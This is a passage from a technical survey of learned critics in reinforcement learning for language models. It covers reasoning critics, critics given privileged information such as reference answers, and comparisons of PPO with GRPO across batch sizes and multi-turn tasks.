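Shan and colleagues argue that some value functions are too complex for any critic to compute in one pass. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, however long the prefix is. With limited numerical precision, it can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ excludes some problems in P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the length of the input.

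Earlier theoretical work showed how to turn any problem in P into a decision process whose values encode the answers. For the hardest problems in P, computing those values is just as hard, so a one-pass critic could not represent them even with many more parameters. A transformer that writes out intermediate steps can solve any problem in P if it can write enough of them. Suppose the reward depends on the output of a 10,000-step program in which each step needs the previous result. A model that writes down each result can trace the program, but a 40-layer network cannot trace it in one pass unless there is a shortcut.

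If this limit matters in practice, larger one-pass critics should be little better than small ones. Shan and colleagues tested this by freezing an actor with eight billion parameters and training critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success on mathematics problems. They compared the critics' estimates with Monte Carlo values at 14,190 prefixes and repeated the training ten times for each size. The one-pass critics' average error was about the same at every size and varied sharply between runs. Critics that reasoned before answering had lower errors at every size, and their errors fell as the critics grew and varied less between runs.

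### Training a critic to reason

Shan and colleagues call their method Generative Actor-Critic (GenAC). Its critic keeps the language model's original output layer. The critic writes about 300 tokens of reasoning and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10, which the program divides by 10. It scores the actor's text after each segment of about 120 tokens. The critic's prompt includes the actor's size and recent average reward, and an instruction to infer the actor's abilities from the partial solution.

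The critic first learns to imitate reasoning written by GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model. It then practices on answers from a fixed actor, using REINFORCE with the reward

1 − (R − V̂)²

When R is 0 or 1, this reward averages 1 − V(1 − V) − (V̂ − V)², so the average is highest when the critic gives the score closest to V. After a sound step with a value of 0.8, the average reward is 0.84 for a score of 8 and 0.80 for a score of 10. In the last stage, the actor and the critic train together.

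The mean squared errors after each stage were:

| Critic | With the description of the actor | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, not trained for the task | 0.129 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, not trained for the task | 0.299 | 0.308 |
| The same model after imitating GPT-5 | 0.137 | 0.164 |
| The same model after practice on outcomes | 0.051 | 0.058 |

Shan and colleagues attribute GPT-5's poor estimates to its lack of information about the actor. GPT-5 may recognize that a solution has begun well, but it can't predict how often this actor would finish it. Giving GPT-5 a description of the actor removed only about a fifth of its error, since a model's size and average score reveal little about how it handles a given problem. Training the critic on the actor's own outcomes helped far more. That training alone reduced the error to 0.056, so the imitation stage mainly kept the critic's reasoning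 at a steady length.

The trained critic was also better at comparing steps. It picked the best of eight possible continuations 33% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary critic and 12.5% for guessing.

The actor improved less. After 200 training steps, its average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 51.90 with GenAC, 50.39 with an ordinary pretrained critic and 50.22 with GRPO. Two more runs with the ordinary critic scored 51.23 and 50.93, while GenAC had only one run. Almost nine-tenths of GenAC's 1.5-point lead over the first ordinary-critic run came from two competition benchmarks with only 30 and 40 problems. The result is encouraging, but chance could account for much of the difference.

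The theory also predicts a small improvement for this experiment. Shan and colleagues set λ to 1, so a better critic could only reduce noise, and averaging over each batch of 1,024 answers already removed much of it. The critic's skill at comparing steps would matter more at a lower λ, where those comparisons determine the credit. The ten-point scale could then become a problem, because many steps change the chance of success by much less than 0.1.

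Shan and colleagues estimate that each iteration takes about 2.1 times as much computation as PPO, because the critic writes more text than the actor. Scoring longer segments or training the critic on only some of its estimates would reduce the computation.

### How much the complexity argument explains

The proof is a worst-case result: it shows that a one-pass critic cannot compute the values of some decision processes, but not that ordinary mathematics problems are among them. It also concerns the values of the best policy, whereas a critic for PPO estimates those of the current actor. A useful critic only needs to be approximately right, and the prefix often contains much of the necessary reasoning already, because the actor has written it out. In the theory, the critic's reasoning can grow with the problem, but GenAC's critic had at most 1,024 tokens in practice. Shan and colleagues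 acknowledge this gap.

Their own experiment suggests that training was part of the problem. The network's design limits every run at a given size equally, but the runs differed sharply, so at least the worse ones fell short of what the same network could do.

Better training has also improved one-pass critics, which don't reason. Qi and colleagues increased the share of variance that their critic explained. Training at only a few positions, the remedy for value flattening, lowered the squared error by 11% to 36%. GenAC's reasoning critic had a 20% lower error than an ordinary critic on problems like those in its training data. These figures come from different actors and tests, but they are no evidence that reasoning helps more than better training does.

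The evidence that reasoning helps a critic is stronger on unfamiliar problems. GenAC's critic had 52% lower error than the ordinary critic on 2024 AIME problems and 49% lower error on science questions, although both critics had trained only on mathematics. This could matter during training, because the actor keeps changing and producing text that the critic hasn't seen.

### An assessment that the actor can read

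GenAC's actor receives only advantages computed from the critic's scores, not the critic's reasoning. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the critic's written assessment to train the actor. The method is meant for agents that act over many turns, such as customer service assistants.

A single language model plays every role, with a different prompt for each. The actor proposes an action. The critic writes a short prediction of what will happen if the actor takes it, then a critique. The actor revises its action using the critique. Training makes the revised action more likely when the actor sees only the original situation, so the trained actor can work without the critic.

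The critic learns by bootstrapping, with its predictions written in words. The program records an action and the situation that followed. A slowly changing copy of the model predicts what will happen from there and combines that prediction with the recorded step into a summary. This summary is the training target for the critic's prediction from before the action. Each target needs only one recorded step, so the critic can learn from old data without waiting for complete new attempts.

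In one example, a customer asks for "a couple of exchanges", but the store's rules allow only one modification to an order. The actor is about to exchange the first item. The critic predicts that the second exchange will then fail, so the actor instead asks whether the customer wants any other changes. A low score would have discouraged the original action without suggesting a better one.

Hong and colleagues compared the method with PPO and GRPO on difficult mathematics problems, the game Twenty Questions and simulated customer service. The success rates, in percent, were:

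| Actor | Method | Mathematics | Twenty Questions | Retail service | Airline service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | PPO | 52.3 | 17.2 | 31 | 14 |
| | GRPO | 52.5 | 18.4 | 32 | 11 |
| | Natural Language Actor-Critic | 56.2 | 26.0 | 42 | 22 |
| 32 billion parameters | PPO | 73.4 | 24.0 | 52 | 41 |
| | GRPO | 71.8 | 25.6 | 49 | 39 |
| | Natural Language Actor-Critic | 72.7 | 32.1 | 56 | 43 |

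The gains are large with the smaller actor, but with the larger one only the gain in Twenty Questions is clearly large. The table gives averages of three runs without error ranges. Revising the action was important to the method. When the smaller actor learned from the most favorably critiqued of four sampled actions instead of from revised actions, its retail score was 29% rather than 42%.

The method lacks the protection of a baseline, because a mistaken critique can lead to a worse action that the actor then learns to imitate. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on the original model's ability to predict plausible outcomes and improve its own actions. They also found that an earlier method's written assessments were almost always positive, and so useless for improving the actor.

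### What a critic may see

A critic can also use information that the actor doesn't have. The 2016 critic for machine translation received the reference translation, and robotics researchers have given critics the full state of a simulator while the actor received only camera images. Researchers call such critics privileged.

At λ = 1, privileged information adds no bias if it is independent of the actor's next token, given the prefix. A grading rubric meets this condition, but the rest of the current answer does not. Below λ = 1, the critic's errors can also add bias, as with any critic.

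In the two-step problem, suppose the critic could see the first step before estimating the value at the start. It would estimate 0.8 if that step was sound and 0.2 if it was flawed. The outcome minus the estimate would then average zero in either case, so the step would receive no credit on average. If the critic also knew the outcome, every advantage would be zero. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* confirmed this with a trained critic. When the critic saw the current answer and its reward, its training loss fell to zero, but its estimates contained no useful information about individual tokens.

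Privileged information can help even an exact critic if the prompt doesn't determine everything that affects the outcome. In Twenty Questions, suppose the hidden word is equally likely to be "raisin" or "olive", and the actor will guess "raisin" 90% of the time and "olive" 10% of the time. Without the hidden word, the exact value is 0.5 and the outcome has a variance of 0.25. With it, the value is 0.9 or 0.1 and the variance falls to 0.09.

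The answer to a mathematics problem follows from the problem itself, so, as Qi and colleagues point out, an exact critic's estimate would not change if it saw the answer. Seeing the answer helps a learned critic because it no longer has to solve the problem. Written reasoning helps in a similar way, by letting the critic work through the problem.

### Critics that see the answer

To value a partly filled Sudoku grid, an ordinary critic has to judge whether the entries fit the solution, which means solving much of the puzzle. A critic given the solved grid can compare the two. Venkatraman and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter actor to fill in one cell per turn and found that the critic was much better when it had the solved grid. The actor trained with this critic earned more reward than one trained with a group average instead of a critic, while the actor trained with an ordinary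 critic earned less than either.

They also gave the critic the answers to a varied set of reasoning puzzles. The actor again did better than with an ordinary critic, but the gain was smaller, especially when the actor wrote eight answers to each puzzle. Across their experiments, the reward tended to improve most where the extra information most increased the critic's explained variance. Each result is an average over two or three runs, but they measured reward only on training tasks, so it's unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to new tasks.

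Qi and colleagues gave the critic the reference answers to their 1,460 solvable mathematics problems, and the actor learned faster on them. Its score on the 2025 AIME also rose faster at first, but it peaked earlier and then declined, which suggests that the benefit may not carry over to other problems when the training set is small. The actor was never given the answers, so it could not have copied them. Better advantage estimates probably helped it fit the small training set sooner, and further training on the same problems then made it worse at others.

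Giving the critic the answers to about 40,300 problems improved training and the AIME score. Giving it official solutions also helped a little, although only about 7,300 problems had one. On open-ended prompts, the critic received the rubric that a language model used to grade the responses. The critic's predictions then explained more of the variance in rewards, but the actor did no better. Qi and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too easy for the rubric to matter.

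Wei and colleagues found a similar gap between the critic's accuracy and the actor's performance. Their critic saw a reference answer and a solution to each mathematics problem. At the last token it explained 97% of the variance in rewards, compared with 53% for an ordinary critic. Yet the two actors' average test scores differed by at most 0.3 points, probably because the critics were almost equally accurate near the start of a response. Once the actor has written its final answer, a critic with the reference only has to check whether the two match, but by then the actor has already made most of the decisions that led to the result. A high explained variance over all tokens can therefore exaggerate how much seeing the reference helps a critic assign credit.

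Another way to use a reference answer is to show it to a copy of the actor and train the actor to imitate the copy. Venkatraman and colleagues warn that this changes the training objective and that the copy may favor reasoning the actor could not have found without the answer. A privileged critic at λ = 1 avoids both problems.

### Critics that see other attempts

Many tasks have no reference answer, but the actor can always make several attempts. Venkatraman and colleagues trained an actor to predict the inputs or outputs of programs, and showed the critic three of the actor's other attempts and their rewards. The actor earned more reward with this critic than with a group average, whereas with an ordinary critic it earned slightly less than with the average.

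They also tested a simpler way to combine the two sources, called TETHER. Its baseline is

b = (1 − ρ) · (average reward of the other attempts) + ρ · V̂

The program sets ρ to the value that best predicted outcomes in earlier batches, so the current outcome never influences its own baseline. Mixing the two estimates can be more accurate than using either alone. For example, if their errors are independent and equal in size, their average has half the squared error. Training starts with ρ = 0 and relies more on the critic as the critic improves.

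TETHER did better than the ordinary critic on all four tasks tested, but it still fell short of the group average on Sudoku. Sudoku was also the task where ρ rose highest, which suggests that the critic eventually became useful. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that the critic's poor early estimates had already set back the actor. Their critics had only 20 updates of pretraining.

All of these experiments used λ = 1. In a separate test on the reasoning puzzles, lowering λ to 0.999888 clearly increased the reward with both ordinary and privileged critics. At that setting, the outcome still has a weight of about 40% at the first token of an 8,192-token answer.

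*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* gives the critic up to 31 other attempts at the same problem, with their rewards. The critic can estimate the value at the start from the average reward, and it can compare the current reasoning with attempts that succeeded or failed. Other attempts helped more than the reference answer did, probably because they also show how the actor tends to solve the problem. Each doubling of the number of attempts lowered the prediction loss by about 10%.

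The squared errors, measured against Monte Carlo values at nine points in each of 16 answers, were:

| Part of the answer | Ordinary critic | With other attempts |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Middle third | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Last third | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The improvement is large, but the ordinary critic was a weak baseline. Always guessing 0.5 would give a squared error of at most 0.25, so the ordinary critic did worse than a constant guess in the middle third.

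The actor's results are more striking. Each method trained a 1.7-billion-parameter actor on 1,024 new answers:

| Training | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.48 | 45.55 | 72.35 |
| GRPO | 18.96 | 58.05 | 79.60 |
| Ordinary critic, λ = 0.99 | 17.29 | 55.08 | 78.90 |
| Critic with other attempts, λ = 0.99 | 16.56 | 57.42 | 79.75 |
| Ordinary critic, λ = 0 | 11.46 | 47.81 | 71.50 |
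| Critic with other attempts, λ = 0 | 29.27 | 70.31 | 84.65 |

With full bootstrapping (λ = 0), the ordinary critic brought almost no improvement, while the privileged critic gave the best results in the table. This is strong evidence that full bootstrapping can work when the critic is accurate enough.

The paper attributes the weaker results at λ = 0.99 to greater reliance on the outcome. That explanation can't hold for long answers, because with 1,000 tokens remaining the outcome is scaled down to about 0.004% of its value. At λ = 0.99, each token's weight is mainly the sum of changes in the critic's estimate over roughly the next 100 tokens. This may blur the credit for individual tokens, but it is unclear whether blurring could explain a 13-point difference on AIME.

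The comparison with GRPO also gives the privileged critic an advantage, because that critic had trained on a large collection of earlier answers and read other attempts at each of the 1,024 problems. Training only on the correct answers in that collection raised the AIME score to just 13.02, so the extra data alone was not enough. But the experiment used one small model, and the critic stayed fixed while the actor trained on a single set of answers. As the actor changed in the program-prediction task, Venkatraman and colleagues kept updating a critic that read other attempts, but only at λ = 1. Neither study tested whether such a critic would stay accurate enough for λ = 0 over a long training run.

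## When a learned critic is worth its cost

A learned critic adds a second large model to store and train, and most developers of reasoning models do without one. Skywork-OR1, Light-R1 and DeepScaleR, three of the open models that followed DeepSeek-R1, all used GRPO, which has no learned critic, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

### The case against a critic

Dropping the critic saves a lot of computation. ReMax, an early method without a critic, has the actor write one extra response by always picking the most probable token, and uses that response's reward as the baseline. Yang and colleagues report that it matched PPO's performance with half the GPU memory and twice the training speed. They add that replacing a critic with extra samples takes unusually few resources in language model training, because the actor can answer the same prompt again without interacting with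 the outside world.

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) questioned whether RLHF suffers from the noisy gradients that critics are meant to reduce. Such noise is a serious danger when training starts from random behavior. But a language model is already pretrained on a vast amount of text, so it gives most of its probability to a few tokens at each position, and they argue that its gradients are stable enough without bootstrapping. When they trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO to be helpful and harmless, the reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell steadily at 0.95, 0.5 and 0.

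They also recommend treating a whole response as one action. In their preferred method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), the actor writes k responses to a prompt, and each response's baseline is the average reward of the other k − 1. RLOO outperformed PPO with every model and dataset they tested.

These results are better evidence against bootstrapping than against critics. The best setting in the comparison of λ values still used a learned critic as its baseline. With a single final reward, treating the response as one action also gives the same average gradient as treating each token as an action. But treating each token as an action allows a different baseline at every prefix instead of only one per response. This matters more for reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens than for summaries and chat replies.

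*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a similar effect of λ in long reasoning tasks. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95, the default in most open implementations, but came close to it at λ = 1. PPO's poor reputation may therefore come partly from a bad default. Even so, a critic that only matches GRPO's performance doesn't justify the extra memory and compute it needs, and the developers concluded that GRPO was more practical for large models. In a small test on number puzzles, *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) also found similar rewards for the two methods, 0.567 for PPO and 0.575 for GRPO.

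### How outcome rewards can credit individual tokens

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same weight, but its updates can still change those tokens' probabilities differently. In *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured each token's probability before and after single GRPO updates. Nearly half of the tokens moved against the sign of their answer's advantage, so many tokens in correct answers became less likely and many in wrong answers became more likely.

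This happens because all tokens depend on the same parameters, and an update for one token changes the probabilities of others. To a first approximation, the log-probability of token j changes by

Δ log pⱼ ≈ (η/N) Σₖ Aₖ (gⱼ · gₖ)

Here η is the learning rate, N is the number of tokens in the batch and Aₖ is the advantage of the answer that contains token k. The product gⱼ · gₖ is large and positive when the gradients of the two tokens are large and point in similar directions.

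Cheng and colleagues used the actor's output layer as an approximation and found that this product is substantial mainly when the same token appears in both places and the actor was unsure of it each time. The product is then proportional to (1 − pⱼ)(1 − pₖ), where pⱼ and pₖ are the probabilities the actor gave the token in the two places. This factor is 0.64 if both probabilities are 0.2, but only 0.01 if both are 0.9. To check the finding on the full model, they left matching, uncertain tokens out of an update. The affected token was then less probable than after the normal update in 75% of cases, compared with 50% when they left out random tokens.

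Opposite signals on shared tokens can therefore cancel. Suppose all ten answers to the two-step problem begin with "Let's see", and the five correct answers have a weight of +1 and the five wrong ones −1. If the gradients for that phrase are similar in every answer, they roughly cancel, because the weights sum to 5 − 5 = 0. Sound steps appear in four correct answers and one wrong one, so their weights sum to +3, while those of flawed steps sum to −3. The update makes sound steps more likely and flawed steps less likely, with little effect on the phrase, even though no model scored the steps or the phrase.

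To test whether the remaining credit is accurate, Cheng and colleagues sampled many completions from just before and just after selected tokens. In both correct and wrong answers, tokens that had become more probable raised the chance of success more than tokens that had become less probable. The average difference was only a few thousandths, as expected if most tokens barely affect the outcome. The difference grew as they increased the batch from 16 to 96 prompts and the number of answers per prompt from one to eight.

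Training programs can weaken the cancellation by splitting a prompt's answers across several updates. Cheng and colleagues kept these answers together and waited until each update had enough correct and wrong answers. This raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 49.1 to 50.8 with a four-billion-parameter model, and from 37.8 to 45.0 with a seven-billion-parameter model. Much of the larger model's gain came from more stable training, because its ordinary run had collapsed.

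The hypothesis explains how GRPO can assign credit to tokens, but the study did not test whether GRPO does so as efficiently as a critic. Tokens would also affect one another in the same way if the weights came from a critic. Cancellation requires the same tokens to recur in answers with different outcomes, so if one attempt in eight at a long task succeeds because of a single unusual command, most of the other unusual tokens in that attempt will get the same credit as the command.

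### What a critic can save

GRPO needs several answers to each prompt, so a fixed number of answers covers fewer prompts than it would with a critic. In Hou and colleagues' mathematics experiments, a batch of 128 answers covered 128 problems with a critic but 16 with GRPO, which used eight answers per problem. A critic can also learn when only one attempt is possible, such as when a user reacts to a single reply.

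Groups also cause delays that a critic avoids. Suppose 90% of attempts at a task finish within ten minutes and the rest take an hour. A group of eight then has a 57% chance of including a slow attempt. When it does, the answers that finished early wait at least 50 minutes while the actor keeps changing. Z.ai returned to a critic for GLM-5.2, one of the leading open models of 2026, because of practical problems of this kind.

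A critic's third advantage is that it can credit each part of an answer separately, but this depends on how accurate the critic is. VinePPO showed that accurate step values improve training, but it got them from extra completions instead of a critic. Critics can also do well without bootstrapping. Wei and colleagues list Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 2025 project that used PPO with λ = 1, among the critic-based methods with strong results relative to GRPO. Because that setting removes bootstrapping, the critic can help only by making updates less noisy.

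### How batch size changes the comparison

Most studies compare the two approaches at a single batch size, so they can't show whether the one that performed better would still do so at another. Wei and colleagues varied the batch size in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO and GRPO used the same actor objective and differed mainly in how they calculated advantages.

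Their theory compares the directions of gradients. Alignment, c, is the cosine of the angle between a method's average gradient and the true gradient, and it is 1 when both point the same way. The noise scale, ν, is the variance of the gradient from a single answer, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. For a batch of B answers, the expected cosine between the estimated and the true gradient is approximately

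c / √(1 + ν/B)

A larger batch shrinks ν/B but cannot raise the cosine above c. Suppose GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 2,000, while PPO with a lot of bootstrapping has c = 0.8 and ν = 500. With 100 answers per update, PPO's cosine is 0.33 and GRPO's is 0.22. With 10,000 answers, PPO's is 0.78 and GRPO's is 0.91. GRPO overtakes PPO at about 2,200 answers per update. If PPO bootstraps less, so that c = 0.98 and ν = 1,200, GRPO overtakes it only at about 18,000.

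Longer tasks should also move the crossover to larger batches, because noise can grow with the number of actions. If both noise scales double, the crossover batch size doubles.

Wei and colleagues tested the formula on two simulated control tasks. In Pendulum, a program swings up a pole and balances it, and in HalfCheetah, it makes a jointed body run. The networks were so small that the researchers could measure the true gradient almost exactly with about two million attempts. The formula's median error was 0.015 in Pendulum and 0.003 in HalfCheetah. In HalfCheetah, PPO had lower alignment than GRPO throughout training and less noise in 66 of 90 comparisons. As the task grew from 5 to 200 actions, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032.

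Training results followed the same pattern. In Pendulum, the batch size at which GRPO overtook the version of PPO that bootstrapped most was 4 when the task had 5 actions, 256 when it had 25, and 65,536 when it had 200. In HalfCheetah with 200 actions, two versions of PPO that bootstrapped less were still ahead of GRPO at a batch size of 65,536. Setting λ to 1 barely changed the scores of the version that bootstrapped least, so its critic helped mainly as a baseline.

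The language model experiments included the mathematics runs described earlier, and others that trained a four-billion-parameter model on tasks in a computer terminal. An attempt in the terminal could take 64 turns and 65,536 tokens, compared with 4,096 tokens for a mathematics answer. PPO used VAPO's length rule for λ, in which a larger α means less bootstrapping. At the first token of a long answer, the outcome has a weight of almost zero for α = 0.1, 14% for 0.5 and 51% for 1.5. The average test scores were:

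| Task | Answers per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
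| | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO's lead was larger on the terminal tasks, reaching 5.9 points, and persisted up to larger batch sizes. This is consistent with the theory about longer tasks, but the two kinds of task differ in many ways besides length.

The critic also saved computation when batches were small. On the terminal tasks, PPO with α = 0.5 and 128 attempts per update scored 33.8 after an estimated 91 hours of GPU time. GRPO needed 512 attempts per update and 342 hours to score 32.9. The 91 hours exclude about 50 hours of critic pretraining, which all the PPO runs on these tasks shared. Including all of that pretraining brings the total to about 141 hours, still less than half of GRPO's. With 2,048 attempts per update, however, GRPO matched both versions of PPO with 18% to 29% less computation.

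The terminal results are the most relevant to current agents, but they rest on one training run per setting. The reported errors come from repeated tests of the same trained model, so they don't measure variation between training runs. The critic also received the grading tests and the target state of each task, which a developer may not have. Wei and colleagues used only one starting model for each kind of task.

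Every terminal run also had 200 updates, so a run with a batch of 128 used 25,600 attempts and one with a batch of 2,048 used about 410,000. The experiment therefore doesn't show which method would score higher if small-batch training ran for longer. With GRPO's groups of 16, a batch of 128 covered only eight tasks. Smaller groups might have helped, although in mathematics and HalfCheetah, groups of 16 gave gradients almost as accurate as the best size tested.

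Despite these limits, the language model results agree with control experiments that used five runs per setting and with several earlier comparisons. SAO beat GRPO when each update used 128 answers, while GenAC's ordinary critic and GRPO performed almost equally when each update used 1,024.

### Tasks with many turns

Attempts at long tasks are expensive, which favors a method that can learn from few of them. Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, designed a critic for this purpose that evaluates whole turns instead of tokens. A conversation with 20 turns of 50 tokens has 1,000 steps for a token-level critic but only 20 for a turn-level one, so information about the outcome has far fewer bootstrapped estimates to pass through. The critic learns the value of a turn a from the target

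r + γV′(s′)

where s′ is the conversation after the other side has replied and V′ is a slowly changing copy of the state-value model. The actor still learns to write token by token, but the turn's advantage serves as the reward for all its tokens.

Zhou and colleagues derived a worst-case bound on the error in the advantages. For turns of up to L tokens, the bound is γ√L times as large for a token-level critic as for a turn-level critic, or 7.6 times as large when γ = 0.95 and L = 64. The turn-level critic can also learn from old conversations, because each target needs only one recorded turn and the reply to it.

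In the game Twenty Questions, where the actor loses a point for each question until it guesses the word, PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to raise its average return just above −17. ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. PPO has a critic too, so this difference doesn't measure the benefit of having one. Much of it probably comes from ArCHer reusing old conversations, which PPO discards. The main experiments used GPT-2, which is very small by current standards.

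Hou and colleagues later got better results from token-level advantages than from turn-level ones. Their critic learned from final outcomes, so it didn't have the long chain of bootstrapped targets that ArCHer was designed to shorten.

SAO, the method of Hou and colleagues, relies on a critic with extensive pretraining, which other developers may not be able to afford. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Li2SAO*, tested a version that trained the critic for only ten steps before the actor began to learn. They used a four-billion-parameter model on two versions of the same task: solving mathematics problems in one turn, and solving them over several turns with a Python interpreter. The percentages of correct answers, averaged over three years of the AIME, were:

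| Method | One turn, step 100 | One turn, step 500 | With Python, step 100 | With Python, step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.1 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 61.8 |
| Lightly trained critic | 25.2 | 61.9 | 45.4 | 63.2 |
| GRPO first, then the critic | 42.5 | 67.0 | 52.2 | 64.6 |

The lightly trained critic was far behind at step 100 in both settings. When the actor began to learn, the critic's explained variance was about −3 in one setting and −5 in the other, so its estimates were much worse than a constant guess. The estimates became better than a constant guess after about 30 to 36 steps, but the actor took much longer to catch up.

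By step 500, GRPO was ahead by 1.7 points on single-turn problems, and the critic was ahead by 1.4 points with Python. Bai and colleagues conclude that GRPO suits reasoning and a critic suits agents. The final scores support this only weakly, because they cover only 90 problems and the critic was ahead on the single-turn problems from 2024. The "agentic" task was also mathematics, so the result is little evidence about agents that browse the web or repair software.

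The last row of the table shows the paper's own method, Li²SAO, which begins with groups of eight answers. In this stage, the actor trains on GRPO's advantages, while the critic learns to predict how far each answer's reward will be above or below the group average. Subtracting the average keeps the critic from lowering its loss merely by recognizing easy and hard problems. A second loss trains the critic to rank correct answers above wrong ones.

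The program then switches permanently to one answer per prompt and uses the critic's advantages. It switches once the critic explains more than 20% of the variance within groups and ranks more than 65% of pairs correctly for ten steps in a row, or after 150 steps at the latest. At step 500, Li²SAO led GRPO by 3.4 points on single-turn problems and by 2.8 points with Python. These leads are small for 90 problems, but the method removed the large early deficit in both settings, which is good evidence that an untrained critic had caused it.
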